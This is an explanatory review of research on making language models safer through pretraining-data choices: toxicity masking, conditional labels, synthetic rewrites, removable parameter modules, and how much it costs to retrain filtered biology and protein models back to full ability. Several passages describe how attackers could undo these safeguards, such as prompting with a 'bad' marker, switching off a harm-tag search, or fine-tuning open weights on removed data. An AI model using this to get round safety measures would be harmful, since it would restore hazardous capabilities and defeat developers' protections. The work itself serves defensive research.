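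The unlikelihood version is riskier when the classifier flags harmless text as toxic. Wang and colleagues applied the penalty only to sentences that were almost certainly toxic, because penalising the doubtful ones made the model slightly worse. Even so, perplexity on harmless Reddit text was 17.9, compared with 17.1 for the masked version. The penalty seems to have made the model less likely to write like a Reddit user in general.

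The choice between unlikelihood training and masking matters for groups whose writing toxicity classifiers misjudge. If a classifier mistakes African American English for abuse, unlikelihood training would teach the model not to write it. Masking would still let the model learn to read the dialect but give it less practice in writing it, which is a smaller loss than removing the pages altogether. For reclaimed slurs, masking may be close to what a developer wants, because the model can learn how a community uses a word without learning to use it itself.

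All these experiments used small models, and Wang and colleagues applied SLUNG only at the end of pretraining. A frontier model is trained on so much more text that it may learn to recognise abuse from the examples a filter misses. A filtered frontier model would probably still do badly on hard cases, such as a new coded insult that appears in only a few threads.

### Labelling harmful text instead

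An older method trains the model to predict harmful text as well, but labels it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, call this conditional training. They used a toxicity classifier to score each sentence in 3.3 billion tokens of text, and put a "good" or "bad" marker before each one based on its score. The model learned what kind of sentence follows each marker. To get clean output, they prompted the model with the "good" marker.

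In a model with 124 million parameters, conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of the output to 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for an ordinary model. Korbak and colleagues also tried filtering, unlikelihood training and two methods that give less toxic sentences more weight. Conditional training offered the best balance between low toxicity and general ability, which they measured by how closely a model's predictions matched GPT-3's. Using the markers from the start of pretraining also worked much better than adding them in a later stage.

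One objection is that the model still learns to write abuse, even if it reserves it for text that follows a certain marker. Wang and colleagues argue that attackers could manipulate such markers, especially if they have the model's weights. They can then start the text with the "bad" marker themselves. The objection is weaker for a model that its developer hosts, although a clever prompt might still get around the marker.

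Labels may also protect against some prompts better than others. Li and colleagues tested two similar methods, one that attaches a numerical toxicity score to each text and one that describes it as toxic or non-toxic. Both methods cut toxicity on Toxigen from 41 to about 20, but on RealToxicityPrompts it fell only from 31 to 28 with one method and to 30 with the other.

SLUNG has no marker to switch, which makes it the better choice for a model whose weights the developer plans to release. But Wang and colleagues did not test whether the model resists adversarial prompts or further training on abuse. If O'Brien and colleagues are right about styles of response, the model probably won't resist for long. That may be tolerable for toxicity, because SLUNG can still reduce the abuse that ordinary users encounter by accident, and someone determined to generate insults doesn't need a language model.

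### Would it be safe for dangerous facts?

Wang and colleagues also used SLUNG to teach a model facts about people it could not name. This was a stand-in for copyrighted material, which a developer might want a model to know about but not reproduce. They trained OLMo 1B on short biographies of invented authors, treating the authors' names as the risky tokens and everything else as harmless. They then asked the model questions that named the authors.

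| Model | Answers containing a name | Fully correct | Partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the biographies | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary training | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

Both SLUNG models rarely produced a name, instead using words such as "she" or leaving the subject out. They answered most of the questions that an ordinarily trained model could answer.

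This result is encouraging for copyright but worrying for dangerous knowledge. The model had learned the facts as usual, and it could recall them once it read a name in the question. If a developer masked the name of a virus but not the description of how to grow it, an attacker could get the description just by typing in the name.

The developer would therefore have to mask the dangerous facts themselves. Rathi and Radford did this with medicine, and their masked model scored little better than chance on medical exams. But an attacker with the weights would need only about a quarter as much medical text to restore the ability as they would for a model trained with token substitution, probably because the masked model had already learned something about the passages from having them as input. That learning is the purpose of masking abuse, but with a weapon recipe it makes the dangerous ability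 easier to restore.

Unlikelihood training looks worse. A model has to learn which temperature in a recipe is correct before it can give that temperature a low probability. The information may then be in the weights with its sign reversed, and an attacker might be able to reverse it back. *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, a forum post, describes an experiment that penalised a model for producing certain passwords. When later training rewarded the model for repeating some of them, it sometimes became more likely to produce others it had only been penalised for.

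Even if SLUNG worked perfectly, a model that learned to recognise the correct steps in a dangerous recipe would have learned most of the recipe. An attacker could suggest twenty possible steps and ask the model which one looks right. The multiple-choice questions in WMDP-Bio measure dangerous knowledge in this way. Insults don't raise the same problem, because recognising one doesn't help anyone write a better one.

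A model released to the public doesn't need that kind of recognition if it only has to refuse a whole subject. Rathi and Radford's substitution model learned such refusals more readily than an unfiltered model did. A company that hosts its own model and needs to tell dangerous biology questions from legitimate ones could use a separate model trained on unfiltered text to do so.

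## Writing synthetic text to fill the gap

Masking and labelling change how a model learns from a harmful page but leave the page as it is. A developer can also have a second language model rewrite the page to preserve its harmless content. The second model can write new documents, too, on subjects that the filter has made scarce. Rewritten pages and new documents are both synthetic text, but they have different limits.

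A rewrite takes its facts from the removed page, so it can include things the writer model never learned, but a new document can contain only what the model has learned or guesses. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) points out that sampling from a model can't create information that its training data lacked. A writer model trained on a filtered corpus will therefore reproduce the gaps in that corpus. Training it on an unfiltered corpus lets it fill them, but it also learns the hazardous material, so somebody has to check that none of it gets into the new text.

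New documents also tend to resemble one another. Jiang and colleagues at Google DeepMind had the model Gemini Pro 1.5 invent 100,000 short conversations and rewrite 100,000 real exchanges from the forum 4chan. The invented conversations overlapped in wording about three times as much as the rewritten ones, which were about as varied as the originals.

### One page, sentence by sentence

Suppose a hazard filter removes an invented page about an outbreak of a viral fever in a small town. A writer model could treat its contents as follows:

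| Part of the page | What a rewrite can do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The first patients came to the clinic in March with a fever and a rash." | Keep it | Doctors need to recognise the symptoms, which don't help anyone make a weapon |
| "The town closed its schools for six weeks, and vaccination ended the outbreak." | Keep it | This is local history and public health |
| Instructions for growing large amounts of the virus | Drop them | The rest of the page makes sense without them |
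| A sentence naming the mutation that let the virus infect vaccinated people | Cannot separate the uses | Vaccine makers need to know the mutation, and so would someone trying to defeat the vaccine |
| A sentence explaining why the usual test missed early cases | Cannot separate the uses | Laboratories need it to fix the test, and an attacker could use it to avoid detection |

Blurring the fourth item to "the virus had changed" would make it safe but useless to a vaccine researcher, while naming the mutation would restore the hazard. Rewriting therefore can't separate hazardous from harmless knowledge in dual-use content any better than token filtering can, although it produces readable prose instead of text with gaps. *Mark, Don't Erase* attributes this problem to the causal structure that the two kinds of knowledge share, in addition to their vocabulary. For example, an explanation of why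 a vaccine failed also shows how to make it fail.

A developer would have to tell the writer where to draw these lines. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts biology into three sets: a very narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, a set of dual-use biomedical research, and a broad set of related, beneficial biology. The sets were designed to test whether chatbots refuse the right questions, but they could also guide a rewrite. The last two items in the table would probably belong in the dual-use set, where the developer still has to decide where to draw the line.

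The rewritten page must also pass the filter that removed the original. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist, for example, would flag even a safe rewrite that mentioned "coronaviruses" and "inactivated vaccine". The developer would need a more accurate second check to let such pages through.

### Safety Pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful web pages into about 100 billion tokens of new text, which they used to train models with 1.7 billion parameters.

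The researchers first needed to find the harmful pages. A version of GPT-4 rated sample pages from 0 (safe) to 5, and they trained a small classifier on 10,000 rated examples. They also had Qwen 2.5-7B, an open-weight language model, score the pages directly. Each page received the higher of the two scores, which catches more harmful pages but also flags more safe ones.

Some of the other models Maini and colleagues tried were poor judges. Llama 3.1-8B gave a score of 4 out of 5 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation. The article jokingly described the sun as a glowing ball that sends radiation at people. They rejected this model as a judge but used it for the rewriting.

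What happened to a page depended on its score:

- **0:** The page stayed as it was.
- **1 to 3:** Llama rewrote the page with an explanation of why the subject was sensitive. The researchers used 12 prompts, for formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures.
- **4 or 5:** The page became a dialogue in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why. Llama then turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson, which the researchers call moral education.

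The last component was a harmfulness tag, a special token inserted at random points in unsafe text until it made up 5% of the length. The model learns to predict the tag near harmful content. When the model generates an answer, a search procedure compares possible continuations, discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag, and chooses among the rest.

To test the models, Maini and colleagues trained them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, then trained them further on school mathematics problems. Further training on harmless material like this tends to make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model complied with after this further training.

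| Pretraining text | Attack success | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | |
| Pages scored 0 only | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| With moral education added | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| With harmfulness tags added | 8.4% | −11.6 |

Filtering alone made the model easier to misuse, which fits O'Brien and colleagues' finding that a filtered model from this project was more easily led by examples of harmful answers. Adding rewritten pages made the model harder to misuse than it was before filtering. Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but their own figures show it made the smallest of the four improvements. They also added each component on top of the earlier ones, so the table can't show how well any of them would work alone.

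The tags worked only when the researchers included them in pretraining. When they added the tags afterwards, attack success was about 30%. The drop to 8.4% probably also depends on the search procedure, which anyone who downloads the model can switch off.

In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) kept the data the same and changed when the rewritten and other safety text first appeared. With ordinary text generation, models were often most robust when they trained on safe pages alone for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining. With a generation method that steers away from harmful text, it was better to include the safety text from the start. The best schedule could therefore differ between open-weight models, whose users may not steer them, and hosted models.

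### Did the lost knowledge come back?

Attack success measures how a model responds to harmful requests. It doesn't show whether the model regained the harmless facts that filtering removed. Maini and colleagues argue that rewriting preserves such facts, but they tested knowledge only with general benchmarks.

The most relevant of these is TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The unfiltered model answered 35.2% correctly, and the model trained only on safe pages answered 34.6%. With the rewritten pages added, the score was 33.0%. These differences are small enough to be noise, and few trivia questions are likely to concern the subjects that the filter removed. Still, the scores are no evidence that rewriting restored knowledge. Testing this would require questions whose answers appear only in the removed pages.

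An example from Maini and colleagues suggests that rewrites would omit many facts. The original page shows a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. Llama turned it into a conversation between a parent and a child. The printed excerpt explains that lynchings were connected to racism, but leaves out the city, the year, the souvenir trade and that the victims were Black. It also says that people were hanging from trees, which the original does not mention. A model could learn from this conversation that lynching was wrong without learning what happened in Duluth.

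Jiang and colleagues tested more directly whether facts survive. They had a model invent 10,000 companies, each with a current chief executive whose name was public and an incoming one whose name was private. They then trained small models on three versions of the text and asked them about both kinds of fact.

| Training text | Public facts answered correctly | Private facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
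| Original | 32% | 26% |
| Redacted by a commercial tool | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten by a language model | 25% | 0% |

The redaction tool removed people's names whether they were public or private. The rewriting model distinguished between the two, and the model trained on its output kept about three quarters of the public knowledge. This is good evidence that rewriting can preserve harmless facts when the instructions specify exactly what to remove, but a page on virology has no such clear division between permitted and forbidden facts.

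The 4chan experiment was closer to toxicity filtering. Gemini rewrote the exchanges to remove abuse, which lowered their average toxicity score from 0.19 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also turned facts from the exchanges into quiz questions. A smaller model trained on the rewritten text answered 92% of 5,000 questions correctly, more than it had before this training. But Gemini chose the facts while rewriting, so the quiz could leave out any that it missed. The researchers also didn't train a model on the original exchanges, so it is unclear how much knowledge the rewriting lost.

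Rewriting takes much more computation than filtering. Jiang and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, it takes about a third of the computation for a full training run on the same text. They found that a smaller model, trained on 10,000 examples, could outperform Gemini Pro 1.5 at removing personal information, so rewriting should usually take less computation than that. A developer would also use much less computation by rewriting only the pages that the filter had removed.

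### Historical documents

Old books and newspapers contain many racist and sexist views, and a developer who uses only public-domain text can't easily find other texts to replace them. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) designed a filter for such a corpus, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. A classifier made for modern web pages did badly on it, reacting to words such as "army" and to text with many capital letters.

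Their own classifier scores each text from 0 to 3 on five scales, four for kinds of discrimination and one for violence. Texts with a total of up to 3 usually stay unchanged. For a total of 4 to 6, or a 3 on a single scale, a language model adds a warning that explains what is wrong with the text. For a total of 7 or more, the model rewrites the text, keeping as much of its style and wording as possible.

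Rewriting can falsify the historical record. Arnett and colleagues report that when a passage contains only a toxic belief, the rewriting model changes it to express the opposite view. If the passage was an editorial in favour of segregation, a model trained on the new version would learn a false version of what the newspaper printed. Adding a warning avoids this problem because it leaves the original words in place.

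Arnett and colleagues didn't train a model, so it is unknown whether their warnings work. *Believe It or Not* (2025) gives some reason for doubt. In that experiment, researchers taught models false facts through synthetic documents, and stating at the top of each document that its contents were false made little difference unless the claims were egregious. A warning above a plausible-sounding racist claim might have just as little effect, although a moral judgement may work differently from a statement about truth.

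In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a model to find the toxic passages in a document and rewrite only those, while trying to keep their meaning. They report that models trained on the rewritten text were less toxic and that the text stayed useful. If an editorial's meaning is itself toxic, however, the method could not both keep the meaning and remove the toxicity.

### When false biology raises the score

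O'Brien and colleagues used rewriting for the opposite purpose. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite 24,453 papers on biological threats to contain false information, then mixed these versions into the annealing data. The models' scores on WMDP-Bio often rose instead of falling.

The false papers made the models slightly slower to learn the real material in later training, at least as measured by multiple-choice questions. In the other tests, the papers did not help and sometimes made the models less resistant to attack.

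O'Brien and colleagues suspect that shortcuts in the questions explain the higher scores, but the scores may also have risen because some of the biology was still true. A paper with a few subtle errors may still be right about which methods scientists use with which viruses. *Mark, Don't Erase* raises a similar concern about models whose knowledge has been deliberately suppressed, since their wrong answers can still contain usable hazardous information.

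The researchers also suspect that their false papers failed to create a consistent set of beliefs because Claude rewrote each one separately. Other experiments repeat the same falsehood many times. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes typically using 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each to implant one false account, such as bad tips for baking a cake. O'Brien and colleagues had fewer documents than that for an entire field, and the errors in them could contradict one another.

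These results matter for *harmless* synthetic text about biology because a rise in the hazard score could come from familiarity with biology or from hazardous details in the new text. Besides using the likelihood form of the test, a developer could ask open questions about particular procedures, or train a comparison model on synthetic text about a distant area of biology, such as plant anatomy. If the comparison model's score rose just as much, familiarity would be the more likely explanation.

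One synthetic article on a rare infection will probably teach a model little. The developer may need hundreds that state the same facts in different ways, and any mistake by the writer would appear hundreds of times. A confident error about a dose could be worse than leaving the gap unfilled.

No published study seems to have used synthetic medical or security text to repair the damage from a hazard filter. Security text is also harder to rewrite, because small changes can stop a program from working. When Jiang and colleagues had a model remove personal information from 1.2 million lines of code, the model occasionally replaced a variable's name with a placeholder, which can introduce an error. A model asked to make an exploit harmless while still teaching how to fix the flaw would have to change much more of the code.

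### Recycling pages that a quality filter rejected

Rewriting has clearer benefits for pages that developers discarded for poor writing, since these usually contain no hazard. *Recycling the Web* (2025) used a model to improve such pages and mixed the results with pages that had passed the filter. Training on the mixture raised average scores on 22 tasks by 1.0 point for a one-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for a seven-billion-parameter model, compared with training on filtered pages alone. The mixture also worked better than doubling the supply of web text. About 82% of the rewritten text in it came from pages that the filter would have discarded.

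A home inspector's page could return to the corpus this way, but not in the inspector's own words. *RePro* (2025) trains a model to rewrite web pages faithfully. The rewritten pages must also pass the quality filter, so the method selects for the style that the filter scores highly. That does no harm if the developer wants only facts about damp walls, but for a page in African American English (AAE), the method could restore the subject matter while removing the dialect.

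### Can a model write a dialect?

A developer could instead ask a model to write new text in AAE. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 228 Black Americans to judge such text. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral each received the beginning of a real interview or tweet, plus two to five genuine examples of the dialect, and continued the passage. The judges also rated the real continuations, without knowing which ones were real.

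The judges rated the texts on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). For sounding like something a Black American would say, the real interviews scored 0.39 and the models' versions between 0.85 and 1.01. For containing features of AAE, the real interviews scored 0.18 and the models' versions between 0.72 and 1.18. On average, the judges did not find the models' interview passages mocking, but they slightly agreed that Llama's tweets sounded like mockery. One judge also strongly agreed that a Mixtral passage with spellings such as "tuh" and "wuz" sounded like mockery.

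Sandoval and colleagues consider these results encouraging for chatbots. Using the same text as training data could be a problem, because a model might learn to use the dialect's features more heavily than real speakers do. The rater guidelines in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) include a check for this fault, described as "piling up dialect features in a way a real speaker would not".

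Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, counted features of the dialect instead of asking for impressions. They compared 272 interviews with native speakers to interviews that three models generated from a short description with no examples of the dialect.

| Uses per 10,000 sentences | Speakers | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
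|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't" | 85 | 254 | 159 | 0.7 |
| Multiple negatives, as in "I don't never have no problems" | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| "Done" for a completed action, as in "I done lost my wallet" | 11 | 4 | 2 | 0.1 |

Gemma used "ain't" three times as often as the speakers, but used multiple negatives less than half as often. GPT-4o-mini almost never used these features, but it left out forms of "to be", as in "he running", nearly twice as often as the speakers. Each model overused one or two well-known features and underused much of the rest of the grammar.

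The invented interviews were also stereotyped in content. When Dunlap and McCoy read ten from each model, they often found absent fathers, poverty, street violence, and escape through basketball or the army. Some of the stories expressed pride in Black history, but many repeated the same phrases. A model trained on such interviews would learn a narrow idea of speakers' lives as well as of their grammar.

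Filtered training data may help explain the caricature. Deas and colleagues note that the imitations of AAE in C4 often exaggerate the dialect's features. A writer model trained on such text has few examples of ordinary speech to correct the exaggeration. If the same filters are then applied to its output, they may keep the passages closest to standard English. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing writer models trained on filtered and unfiltered corpora. Later training as a chatbot may also push a model towards standard English.

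The models in Sandoval and colleagues' experiment may have sounded more authentic because they had real examples to imitate. A developer who wants good synthetic African American English (AAE) therefore probably needs real AAE first, and speakers to judge the results. Even then, a few thousand examples would cover only some of the regional and social variety that a large corpus needs.

Reclaimed language is harder still. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) asked Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women about slurs that some members of their communities have reclaimed, and found that opinions varied within each community. A rule for when a writer model should keep such a word would therefore be wrong for many of the people it was supposed to represent.

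A rewriter could also erase expressions that aren't slurs. *SLAyiNG* found that toxicity classifiers gave high scores to drag slang such as "throw shade", much of which has roots in African American and Latino communities. If a developer used those scores to decide what to rewrite, the rewriter would replace the slang with ordinary English. The new sentence might keep the facts, but the model trained on it would lose an example of how people use the expression. Keeping such sentences, and masking them if necessary, is better than paraphrasing them.

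## Restoring removed knowledge for approved users

A vaccine maker and an attacker may need the same fact about a virus, and rewriting the training text cannot help one without helping the other. A developer can instead leave the fact out of the public model and restore it only for approved users. The developer could train a second model on the removed text, give the filtered model access to a restricted database, or store the knowledge in parameters that it can delete before a public release.

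### A second model trained on the removed text

Kyle O'Brien, who led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, has proposed splitting a filtered model into two copies after annealing. One copy would get the usual assistant training and serve more than 99% of users. O'Brien suggests it might be useful up to the first year of a doctorate. The other would get further pretraining on the text that the filter removed, plus any other sensitive text the developer holds, before also being trained as an assistant. Only people who register in advance, such as biologists, could use this second copy.

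The developer runs the long first stage of pretraining only once, but a model may not learn a subject as well late in training as it would from the start. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* tested this with a model of 800 million parameters. The researchers trained it on 16 billion tokens of general text, then trained a separate copy on each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, using about 40 million tokens per subject. Lisp, a programming language, stood in for private code. They mixed in general text so that the copies would not forget what they had learned in the first stage.

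The copies predicted text in their own fields about as well as models that had seen the specialist text throughout pretraining. This is encouraging, but the four fields together amounted to only 1% of the general text, and predicting text in a field such as virology is much easier than advising experts in it.

Every full copy also needs its own hardware, even if few people use it. Adapters avoid this by adding small sets of extra parameters to one shared model. In tests, a single adapter worked about as well as a full copy, but performance generally fell when several were active at once, as they would be for a laboratory that needed more than one restricted subject.

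### A restricted database

A model can use facts it never learned if they are included in its input. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could give it access to a database of dual-use documents only when it is working for a trusted user.

The researchers tested whether filtered models could use information supplied in the prompt, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. But the researchers had asked for questions that the abstract would make trivial for a non-expert, so the result shows only that a filtered model can find a stated fact. A virologist's work is more like comparing twenty papers that disagree, and a model that has learned little virology may not know which papers to look for.

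The database has practical advantages over a second model. The developer can immediately withdraw a document or a user's access, and can let a clinician read about diagnosing a disease without also giving them access to papers on how to alter the virus that causes it.

Restoring knowledge through a database conflicts with another defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried. Circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, stopped models from answering biology questions even when the answer was in the prompt. A developer might want that protection against outsiders who paste in their own documents, but it would also make the database useless to approved users unless they had a version of the model without circuit breaking.

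### Parameters that a developer can delete

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes selective gradient masking, which confines knowledge of a subject to a small part of the model. A gradient is the set of changes that a training example would make to the model's parameters. The method blocks some of those changes, depending on the subject of the text.

In their main experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to isolate biology. In each layer they set aside one of 32 attention heads, which carry information between words, and 64 of 4,096 hidden units, which process it further. The training then depended on the article's label:

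- **Biology:** The whole model reads the article, but only the set-aside parameters change.
- **Confidently labelled as another subject:** The developer switches off the set-aside parameters, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- **Everything else:** Training proceeds as usual, and any parameter can change.

After training, the developer zeroes out the set-aside parameters. Unlike loss masking, this method lets the model learn to predict the hazardous text, but in parameters that the developer can remove.

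The method works better than filtering when the classifier misses some text. Once the set-aside parameters have begun to specialise, training on an unlabelled biology article mostly changes those parameters. Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the target. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, a fifth of the total. After they deleted the set-aside parameters, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. The leakage of Spanish into the remaining parameters also shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, although all of these models are tiny by current standards.

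For approved users, the developer would keep the set-aside parameters. Shilov and colleagues report the results as a compute penalty, where 85% means that an ordinary model needs only 15% of the compute to predict biology articles equally well.

| Version | Penalty on biology, parameters kept | Penalty on biology, parameters deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict masking | 85% | 99% |
| Relaxed masking | 30% | 88% |

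Strict masking produced a good public model, but the specialist model was bad because training on biology articles could change so few parameters. The relaxed version set aside four times as many hidden units and also let biology articles change some shared parameters. This made the specialist model much better, but it left the public model with more biology knowledge than a model trained with an ordinary filter, which had a penalty of about 95%.

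Masking also weakened the model somewhat in neighbouring subjects. After deletion, the strict version had a penalty of 38% on medicine, chemistry and environmental science, compared with 7% for a filter that removed only biology articles and 67% for one that also removed articles on those three subjects. Shilov and colleagues still consider this a good trade, since medical articles teach biology.

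*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* extends the idea with a separate module for each restricted subject. Training on specialist text always updates that subject's module but updates the shared parameters only some of the time (half the time in the 800-million-parameter model). With four modules, one training run gives 16 combinations of subjects. The five combinations tested performed similarly to five separately filtered models, and the modular model took a fifth of the training compute. Unlike the adapters, the modules worked just as well together as alone.

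The modular model's advantage over filtering was clearer when only half of the documents had subject labels. The filtered models then predicted the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model trained with 85% of the compute, compared with 60% for the modular model. Even 60% is far too much knowledge to leave in a public model if the subject is dangerous.

The researchers trained modular models of up to five billion parameters but did not test whether the knowledge stays separated after the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They also warn that it may be impossible for any method to separate abilities that overlap heavily. For example, a virology module might hold much of what a family doctor needs.

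### What restoration costs

A company that hosts its models can give approved users access to the restored version without releasing its weights. If the weights of the filtered model are public, anyone with the right data can try to restore the knowledge.

The October 2026 study of protein models by Maiwald and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, measured what this would cost. Filtering had weakened the models mainly on viral proteins, and the larger models most. The researchers then trained the filtered models on the removed proteins until they predicted viral proteins as well as unfiltered models of the same size. At $4 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, their measurements imply these costs:

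| Parameters | Computing cost of full recovery |
|---|---|
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 |

For the largest model, recovery took at most about 0.4% of its pretraining compute. Recovery made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but the restored model was otherwise a good substitute for an unfiltered one. After Maiwald and colleagues trained both on laboratory measurements of mutations, the two models were almost equally accurate.

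O'Brien's second model would evidently work for proteins and cost very little, which would help an attacker as much as an approved laboratory. The figures exclude the cost of finding and preparing the data, but most of the relevant protein sequences are already public.

Maiwald and colleagues note that the cost rose with model size and could become an obstacle for much larger models. If it rose only in proportion to the number of parameters, restoring the removed knowledge to a trillion-parameter model would cost roughly $16,000 to $26,000. That would stop some individuals but very few organisations. This estimate extrapolates the trend more than 300-fold, so the true figure could be very different.

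### Genetic models

Two earlier studies tried to restore abilities in Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA. Its developers had left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) built a set of tests called BioRiskEval, described in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. They trained Evo 2 on some species from a group of closely related viruses, then tested it on a species they had held back. After less than an hour of training on one chip, the model predicted the new species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training data. More distant relatives were harder to predict. In one case perplexity fell by only about 20% after 20 times as many training steps, and in another it did not fall significantly after 40 times as many.

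Longer training also improved Evo 2's predictions of how mutations affect viruses. The training took about 29 hours of chip time and raised the predictions' correlation with laboratory measurements from 0.03 to 0.16, closer to that of an unfiltered protein model.

Evo 2 may have kept some of the ability despite the filtering. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson trained linear probes on Evo 2's internal activity without retraining the model. The probes predicted the effects of mutations about as well as the unfiltered protein model did, but they had learned from 5,600 measured mutations, so some of what they predicted may not have been in Evo 2 beforehand. Wei and colleagues also caution that correlations of around 0.2 are far too low for reliable misuse.

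Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found a weaker recovery. They retrained Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect humans, then tested how well it could predict which mutations would help the COVID virus (not one of the 110) escape the immune system. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the retrained model scored 0.59 and a specialised tool scored 0.8. The model had become much better at predicting the 110 viruses, but on 12 others its advantage over a version trained on harmless viruses could have been due to chance.

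Neither study had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so neither could measure how much of the lost ability came back. Maiwald and colleagues were able to measure this because they trained matched pairs of models.

### Why the language models held out longer

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered language models for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of papers related to biological threats, and the models still resisted relearning the removed knowledge. Safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. In the University of Oxford's announcement, co-author Stephen Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

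The experiment does not support so strong a claim. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of those training runs would cost about $50, and they conclude that somebody could reverse the filter for less than $100. That conclusion goes a little too far in the other direction, because it assumes that the models had recovered by the end of the attack, when they had withstood it. Still, $50 is very little money, and by the usual rule of thumb the attack took slightly less computation than full recovery of the largest protein model.

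| Study | Model | Further training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Language, 6.9 billion parameters | 305 million tokens, about $50 | Still resistant on factual questions |
| Shilov and colleagues | Language, 254 million parameters | 92 million biology tokens | Predicted biology articles as well as an unfiltered model |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein, 3 billion parameters | $47 to $79 | Predicted viral proteins as well as an unfiltered model |
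| Wei and colleagues | Genetic, 7 billion parameters | Under one hour on one chip | Predicted close relatives of the new training data well |

The attackers' data probably explains much of the difference. Maiwald and colleagues gave their models the whole category of removed proteins. O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 papers, each shown twice, a tiny sample of the millions of documents their filter had removed. O'Brien now proposes further pretraining on all the removed text for approved users. He and his colleagues did not test this, and their filtered models might recover much more with it.

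The tests also measured different things, and the last three rows concern prediction, which can improve well before a model has learned particular facts. Related viruses share much of their genetic sequence, so learning about one helps with the others, whereas facts in scientific papers are often less connected.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much. Anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more, so they expect good data to be the main obstacle. They report that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help.

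An approved laboratory's one real advantage over an attacker is that the developer already has the removed text, which is expensive to obtain. If the developer gives the laboratory this text to train on, a leak would permanently remove that advantage. It is safer for the developer to train the model and host it for the laboratory.

Newer methods are designed to make retraining harder. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) puts selected units into a state where training barely changes them. Such a method would hinder an approved laboratory working from the public weights as much as anyone else, so the laboratory would again depend on the developer for a restored version.

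### If the model can look it up

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained in a post on X why the company did not think filtering was the right defence against chemical and biological weapons. He acknowledged filtering's main attraction, which is that a model without dangerous knowledge would be safe even if someone broke through its refusals or stole its weights. But filtering out only the most directly relevant text had a fairly small effect, and removing enough to matter would probably have meant losing a very broad range of biology and chemistry.

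Jerry Wei also expects filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic tried filtering that kind of data too, but this did not provide enough assurance. The company prefers to screen requests and answers with classifiers, which it can update when people find ways around them.

The post gives no numbers, so it is hard to compare with published experiments. It conflicts less than it seems to with the positive report from Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, because their filter left about two thirds of the measured weapons knowledge in place. O'Brien has asked whether Anthropic tried replacing the removed documents with related harmless ones, which might have reduced the damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

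Some readers of the post have drawn the stronger conclusion that filtering would be redundant for a model with web search if its other safeguards worked. They argue that even a perfectly filtered model could look up whatever it lacked. To prevent that, the developer would have to train the model not to search for such things, or monitor what it reads and writes. If those safeguards worked, they would also stop a model that already had the knowledge.

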